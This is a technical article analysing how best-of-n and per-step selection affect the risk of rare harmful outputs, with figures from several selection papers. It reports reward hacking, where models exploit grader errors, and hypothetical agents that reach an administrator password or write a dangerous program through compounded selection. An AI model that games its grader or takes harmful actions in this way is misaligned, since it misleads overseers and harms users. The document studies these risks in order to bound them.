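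A heavy tail can help if correct answers fill it. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) therefore compares the scores of correct and incorrect answers. Best-of-2 improves on a single sample if a correct answer outscores an incorrect one more than half the time. At large n, whether the selected answer is correct depends on which group has more of the extreme scores.

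If both groups follow bell curves, reward hacking occurs when correct answers have the higher average score but incorrect answers vary more. The highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

n* = exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

Suppose correct answers score 1 on average and incorrect ones 0, and the correct scores have a standard deviation of 1:

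| Standard deviation of incorrect scores | n* |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 268,000 |
| 1.3 | 259 |
| 1.5 | 7 |

A small difference in spread can therefore determine whether best-of-1,000 is a good idea. Yano and colleagues examined 2,878 pairings of a language model with a problem from math and programming tests, using 10,000 answers for each pairing. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often had larger variance, so the conditions for reward hacking were common. Even when the selected answer is eventually correct as n grows, the failure rate shrinks only as a power of n if scores follow bell curves, whereas it would shrink exponentially with a perfect checker.

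An operator doesn't know which answers are correct, so Yano and colleagues fit two bell curves to the scores seen so far and assume that the one with the higher mean represents correct answers. After at least 32 samples, their method stops sampling if the other curve is wider and the number of samples has passed the estimated n*. With the reward model most prone to hacking, this raised accuracy and saved computation on problems where accuracy would have fallen, but it didn't help where accuracy would have kept rising. If wrong answers score higher on average, the assumption fails and the estimate is misleading.

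### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, adjust the proxy scores. They train a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal features. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unlike those it was trained on, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error, a penalty they call "caution", from each answer's proxy score. They then select the answer with the highest adjusted score.

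They tested it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OASST, the reward model that had also led best-of-n astray in Huang and colleagues' experiment. They trained the network only on answers to GSM8K problems, then applied it to harder math problems (MATH-500) and to a varied set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). Accuracy at n = 512 was:

| Test | Proxy score alone | Score minus penalty | Penalty alone |
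|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, selecting by proxy score alone reached 79.3 percent at a smaller n. Much of the gain at n = 512 therefore comes from avoiding a decline that a smaller n would also have avoided. With each method at its best n, caution added about three percentage points. On the other two tests, picking the most familiar-looking answer and ignoring the proxy score worked better than combining the two, which suggests that the reward model's scores were actively misleading there.

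Among 1,000 answers to a word problem about laundry, the reward model ranked a long, step-by-step solution first, although it was wrong and did not follow the required format. The penalty lowered it to 996th. For another problem, the penalty raised a short, correct answer from 976th to first.

Yu and colleagues expect similar results on safety tasks, but they tested only reasoning tasks. A harmful answer, however, may look completely familiar. If a model was trained on many confidently written cleaning guides, an answer that recommends mixing bleach and vinegar could receive almost no penalty.

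## Repeated selection and selection at every step

Best-of-n multiplies expected harm by at most n if a program selects once and the harm depends only on the output it returns. That condition is the fourth premise of the argument for transfer, and many real systems don't meet it. A chatbot service may use best-of-n millions of times a day, and an agent that writes software may use it to choose every command it runs. How repeated selection affects the limit depends on whether the harms of separate choices add up or come from their combination.

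### Harms that add up

Suppose a program makes T selections, and each harmful output does its damage alone. The limit for one selection then extends to all of them:

1. Assume that the base harm rate is at most p after every history the program actually reaches.
2. Each selection then causes harm with probability at most n·p, whatever came before it.
3. Expected harms add, so the expected number of harmful outputs is at most T·n·p.

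The multiplier stays at n however large T is, but the total grows with use. If p is one in a million, a service that answers ten million requests a day should expect up to ten harmful answers a day without selection and up to 160 with best-of-16.

To keep the expected number of harms below some total h, a developer can set n to at most h/(T·p). With h = 0.01 and p still one in a million, that allows n = 10 for 1,000 decisions. For 10,000 decisions it allows only n = 1, which means no selection, so selecting would require a safer base or fewer decisions. More decisions also require more testing. Showing that best-of-16 stays below h = 0.01 takes about 4,800 clean samples for one decision and 4.8 million for 1,000.

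### Harms that come from a combination

Suppose an agent makes ten edits to a program. Each edit can be written in a short form that is harmless by itself, but using the short form for all ten opens a security hole. The base model writes the short form one time in ten, independently at each edit, so the hole appears in one run out of 10 billion.

If the scorer gives shorter code higher scores, best-of-8 picks the short form whenever any of the eight candidates has it, which is 57 percent of the time. All ten edits then use the short form in about one run in 280. Selection makes the hole 36 million times as likely, even though it makes the short form no more than six times as likely in any single edit. Testing edits one at a time would give a base harm rate of zero, so the formula T·n·p would predict no harm.

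The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Selecting among n samples at each step can multiply each step's probability by up to n, so over T steps it can multiply the sequence's probability by up to n^T. For n = 8 and T = 10, this is about 1.07 billion. The actual factor approaches this limit when every step in the harmful sequence is rare under the base distribution.

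Taylor illustrated the problem with two independent games. In each one, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number, and the base distribution is uniform. A quantilizer with q = 0.125 can rank the numbers in each game separately, or it can rank pairs of numbers by their total. The last row of this table adds gentler selection in each game, for comparison:

| Selection | What it allows | Largest ratio for a pair | Average total score |
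|---|---|---|---|
| Top 12.5% in each game | Both numbers at least 0.875 | 64 | 1.88 |
| Top 12.5% of pairs | Total at least 1.5 | 8 | 1.67 |
| Top 35.4% in each game | Both numbers at least 0.646 | 8 | 1.65 |

If all the harm lies in pairs where both numbers are at least 0.875, selecting in each game separately produces such a pair every time. The base distribution produces one one time in 64, and selecting among pairs does so one time in eight. With only two games, weakening each selection, as in the last row, restores the factor-of-eight bound and scores almost as well as selecting among pairs.

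### The additive assumption and what it can miss

Taylor also showed that separate quantilization keeps its factor of 1/q if the cost of a pair of actions is the sum of their individual costs. The T·n·p limit follows from the same assumption. She then gave an example of how dangerous the assumption can be.

In a hypothetical example, a trading AI buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution is a fair coin. A separate computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. If the trades spell out the code of a dangerous AI, this launches it. Each trade in that sequence is only twice as likely as it was under the coin, but the whole sequence is 2^1,000,000 times as likely. Someone who assumed that harm adds up across trades would wrongly conclude that the trading AI is at most twice as harmful as random trading.

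Taylor did not expect independent quantilization to produce this outcome, and there is no reason to expect a score based on profit to favor the next bit of a dangerous program. If a scorer did favor it, however, a small number of samples per trade would be enough. Choosing the best of 21 samples every minute would miss the required bit less than once in two million trades, and would write the full million-bit program correctly 62 percent of the time. Choosing among complete trading histories would require around 2^1,000,000 samples to do the same.

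Taylor left open whether some condition between these extremes would permit separate selections but rule out the trader. A partial answer is to require that every harm depend on at most k decisions. If the candidates for each decision also come from the same distribution whatever happened earlier, selection multiplies expected harm by at most n^k. For n = 8 and harms that depend on at most two decisions, the factor is at most 64, even over thousands of decisions. But a developer would have to know k to use this bound, and the candidates an agent generates usually depend on what it has already done.

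### Limiting how often a system enters each state

A later extension of the quantilizer, called quantilal control, handles decisions that affect one another. It uses a Markov decision process, a model in which a system's next state depends only on its current state and the action taken. Each state has a known reward and an unknown, non-negative penalty. The system's policy should do well under the worst penalties that keep a trusted policy's average penalty within a fixed limit.

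The best policy maximizes

expected reward − η × (largest ratio of time spent in a state),

where η sets how much weight the hidden penalty gets. The ratio compares the share of time that the new policy spends in a state with the share that the trusted policy spends there, with later moments counting for less. This is the quantilizer's probability ratio again, applied to states instead of actions.

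Suppose human administrators spend 0.01% of their time logged in with full control of a server. A policy with a ratio limit of eight can spend at most 0.08% of its time in that state, however many steps it takes to log in. Running best-of-8 selection separately at each step does not guarantee this limit.

The method requires a finite number of states, known rules for moving between them, and known state frequencies for the trusted policy. Each penalty must also depend on a single state, and the penalties must add up over time. Under these assumptions, an optimal policy always exists. If later steps are discounted by a constant factor per step, this policy needs to depend only on the current state. It usually has to be random, as a quantilizer does. Linear programming can find it in polynomial time, so quantilizing over time is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning.

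This protects against the stock trader if the state includes the contents of the file. Coin flips almost never reach a state where the file holds the dangerous program, so the ratio limit keeps the trader out of that state. If the state includes only the share price, the penalty can't be assigned to any state and the guarantee doesn't apply.

Language models make this choice difficult because each token can depend on all the text before it. If the state is the whole text so far, the ratio for states becomes the ratio for whole sequences, which covers combined harms. But 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10^940 different texts, so an algorithm that has to list the states is impractical. A shorter description of the state would make the computation possible, but it would not cover harms that depend on what it leaves out.

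### Choosing answers, blocks or tokens

When a program chooses among complete answers, the ratio is at most n. It can also choose at every block of text or every token, and for a 200-token answer with n = 8 the limits are very different:

| Unit of selection | Number of selections | Largest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 1 | 8 |
| Block of 20 tokens | 10 | 1.07 billion |
| Single token | 200 | About 10^181 |

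Developers select in blocks because it takes far fewer samples than selecting among complete answers. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) trains a "prefix scorer" to predict the finished answer's reward from an unfinished one. The method draws several continuations of fixed length, keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, and repeats from there. A user can start reading after the first block instead of waiting for n complete answers.

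In an experiment that rewarded long answers, choosing among six samples per block gave about the same length and KL divergence as choosing among 50 complete answers. Block selection also helped when the goal was helpful and harmless answers, but it did not match ordinary best-of-n, and smaller blocks generally gave a worse trade-off. The prefix scorers may be partly responsible, since even on complete answers they agreed with human preferences only 63 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the ordinary reward model.

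*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* explains the savings with a simplified model, in which an answer is a string of independent symbols and its score is the average of their scores. If the probabilities could be controlled exactly, tilting each symbol toward higher scores would give the same trade-off between score and KL divergence as tilting whole answers. With sampling, the two methods need very different numbers of samples. Suppose an answer has 200 symbols, each of which is good half the time. Best-of-2 for each symbol raises the average share of good symbols to 75 percent, regardless of the answer's length. Reaching 75 percent by choosing among whole answers would take at least 50 billion answers for an even chance, because the averages of long answers cluster tightly around one half.

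Selecting at every symbol also removes most of the protection. Best-of-2 makes each good symbol 1.5 times as likely, so the answer with 200 good symbols becomes about 10^35 times as likely. If that answer does harm that the score does not count, the risk stays small only because the answer is extremely rare under the base distribution. The paper says that real text has neither independent symbols nor additive scores, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and don't predict what a language model would do. Selecting at every symbol also requires running the scorer at every symbol, which takes a lot of compute when the scorer is a large model.

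### The price of keeping the bound

Consider a task with ten steps in which a model gets each step right half the time, and suppose the scorer can always recognize a right step. Selection at every step solves the task cheaply. Selection over longer stretches takes more work but keeps a much tighter limit:

| Procedure | Steps generated | All ten steps right | Limit on the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
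| No selection | 10 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Best-of-2 at each step | 20 | 5.6% | 1,024 |
| Best-of-8 at each step | 80 | 96% | 1.07 billion |
| Best-of-32 for each half | 320 | 41% | 1,024 |
| Best-of-1,024 over whole runs | 10,240 | 63% | 1,024 |
| Best-of-3,070 over whole runs | 30,700 | 95% | 3,070 |

Three of these procedures have the same limit of 1,024. With that limit, selecting a few times among long stretches succeeds far more often than selecting many times among short ones, but it requires much more generation. Choosing among whole runs takes nearly 400 times as much generation as best-of-8 at each step to reach the same success rate.

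Keeping the total ratio near 1,000 over ten steps therefore limits n to 2 per step, since 2^10 is 1,024 and 3^10 is 59,049. Over 100 steps, even n = 2 far exceeds that ratio. A developer could select with n = 2 at ten important steps and take a single sample at the other 90. Alternatively, the program could draw 15 candidates at every step, discard the lowest-scoring one, and choose at random among the other 14. This multiplies probabilities by at most 15/14 at each step, or 991 over 100 steps. It takes 1,500 samples and raises the average score quantile at each step only from 0.50 to 0.53.

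### KL accounting for blocks

Beirami and colleagues extended their KL formula to selection by blocks. The logarithm of an answer's probability ratio is the sum of the logarithms for its blocks, and each block contributes at most ln n − (n−1)/n on average. The KL divergence of the complete answer is therefore at most

(expected number of blocks) × [ln n − (n−1)/n].

Choosing the best of n = 8 samples for each of ten blocks can produce a KL divergence of about 12 nats from the base distribution. Ordinary best-of-n reaches 12 nats at about n = 460,000, so sampling 80 blocks may shift the distribution as far as sampling 460,000 complete answers would. The largest possible ratio of an answer's probability after selection to its base probability is higher still, at 8^10, or about 1.07 billion.

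*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the formula to answers in blocks of 16 tokens. Its figures imply about 15 blocks per answer, which gives the ratios in the last column:

| Samples per block | Limit on KL divergence (nats) | Largest ratio over 15 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 | 33,000 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 1.1 billion |
| 8 | 18.1 | 3.5 × 10^13 |
| 16 | 27.7 | 1.2 × 10^18 |

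Sampling twice per block has the same KL limit as best-of-47 over complete answers, but its largest ratio is 33,000 instead of 47. With 16 samples per block, the KL limit exceeds the 20 nats available to Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher. The reward that the method aims to raise also increased each time the number of samples per block did, so a developer who watched only the reward would have had no reason to stop at two.

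### Agents that select each action

One way to improve agents is to select each action separately. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) describes an embodied agent that samples several actions at every step. A second model scores each action several times, and the agent takes the one with the best average score.

*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on long command-line tasks. At each turn, one language model proposed several commands and a more capable model picked one to run. With four or eight candidates, accuracy improved by 5 to 10 percent. The agents also needed substantially fewer turns, repeated failed commands less often and followed instructions better.

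The factor n^T is a worst case. A good selector can reject harmful actions at every turn, and shorter runs involve fewer selections, which makes the factor smaller. But the experiment measured success and working habits, so it can't establish how selection affects rare severe harm. Limiting the total ratio to about 1,000 over ten turns also leaves little room for this kind of improvement, because it allows at most two candidates per turn, and the results with two were very similar to those with no selection.

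Choosing among complete runs would keep the ratio at n, but Bhandari and colleagues explain why this is often impractical. It requires n separate copies of the environment, and an agent working on someone's own computer has only one. Running the attempts one after another would let each affect the next, so they would no longer be samples from the same distribution. Where copies are available, the bound covers the combined harm of all n candidates, so total expected harm stays within n times the base level even if every attempt has real effects.

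### Contexts where nobody checked the base

Selection at every step can fail even when a single action does all the damage. The T·n·p limit assumes that the base is safe after every history the program reaches, but selection changes which histories it reaches.

Suppose an agent can obtain an administrator's password through four unusual steps, and the base model takes each step one time in ten. The base model therefore gets the password in one run out of 10,000. Once it has the password, one sampled action in ten does serious damage, so damage occurs in one run out of 100,000.

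If a scorer favors all five actions because they finish the task faster, an agent using best-of-8 at each step gets the password in 10.5 percent of runs and does damage in 6 percent. A developer who averaged the base harm rate over all five decisions in unselected runs would get two in a million. Multiplying this by five decisions and n = 8, the developer would calculate a limit of 0.008 percent, but the actual damage rate is about 750 times higher. A test of 10,000 unselected runs would probably have reached the dangerous situation at most once.

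The same shift in contexts matters for the method of Bhandari and colleagues. For it to improve an agent, the selected actions must be better than the agent's usual ones, averaged over the situations the agent visits when selecting. A selector that works well in ordinary situations might fail in the situations its selections lead to.

To restore the T·n·p limit, a developer has to measure the base harm rate in the contexts that selection reaches. The candidates the agent draws at each step are base samples in those contexts, so checking the discarded ones takes more labor but no more sampling. The measured rate no longer applies once the developer changes the scorer or n, because the agent may then reach different contexts.

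Limiting the ratio for whole runs would also cover this problem, because that ratio includes the probability of reaching the dangerous context. Best-of-8 over complete runs would cause damage in at most eight runs out of 100,000. However, in the table of ten-step procedures, choosing among whole runs took hundreds of times more generation to reach the same success rate.

### Search that exploits its scorer

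Experiments on mathematics problems show how a scorer can lead a search into bad contexts. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares beam search with drawing the same number of complete solutions without a scorer. Beam search keeps several unfinished solutions, extends each in several ways, and retains the continuations with the highest scores. The measure was the share of problems with at least one correct solution, so if beam search did worse, it was because of what it discarded along the way.

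With a scorer that estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer, the advantage of search in percentage points was as follows:

| Problems from the MATH test | One complete solution | 32 complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest level | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Hardest level | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Hardest level, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 |

Search did better than plain sampling when the program could generate only one solution, but sampling overtook it as the number of solutions grew. Search fell furthest behind on the hardest problems and on a difficulty level that the training had left out, where it should have been most useful. In 77 to 89 percent of failed searches, the program had generated unfinished solutions that could still lead to the right answer, but discarded them because the scorer ranked them too low. The models had only 7 billion parameters and are weak by the standards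 of late 2026, so the exact points at which sampling overtook search probably don't apply to current systems.

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, explain such failures mathematically. They treat each score as the true value of an unfinished solution plus a limited bias and random noise. Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that at least one can still succeed, but it also adds dead ends, and one of them may get the highest score through a lucky error. If the search keeps only one candidate, it cannot recover from choosing a dead end.

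These risks compound as the number of steps grows. A search with a 2 percent chance of taking a dead end at each step fails 64 percent of the time over 50 steps. Keeping w candidates reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the search still fails if at least w dead ends outrank every viable solution. Joo and Klabjan therefore designed a rule that favors high-scoring candidates that differ from one another, so that a single scoring error is less likely to affect all of them. The rule improved guided search by 17 to 35 percent on average and beat the other methods in 14 of 16 settings.

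However, Joo and Klabjan's rule doesn't restore the harm bound. It may make a harmful sequence less likely in practice, but it still selects at every step, so the limit on the ratio still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

### Repeated training rounds

Training can compound selection even without a long sequence of actions. If a model repeatedly learns to imitate its own best-of-n outputs, as in Sessa and colleagues' method, k rounds of exact imitation can make an output up to n^k times as likely as it was at the start. Five rounds of best-of-4 use only 20 samples per prompt but select as strongly as best-of-1,024. Beirami and colleagues cite Llama 2 as a model whose developers used best-of-n outputs for further training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on a model trained for a long time against a weak grader, although by reinforcement learning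 instead of separate rounds of selection. The model's rate of exploiting the grader's errors ended 26 percentage points higher than it started on medical questions and 12 points higher on science questions. On an outside medical test, quality peaked at training step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while a model trained with a stronger grader kept improving. A developer can keep the factor at n by drawing every round's candidates from the original model, but matching the selection strength of five compounded rounds of best-of-4 would then take 1,024 samples per prompt instead of 20. That limit applies only to the selected training examples, so the developer still has to measure the trained model's base harm rate.
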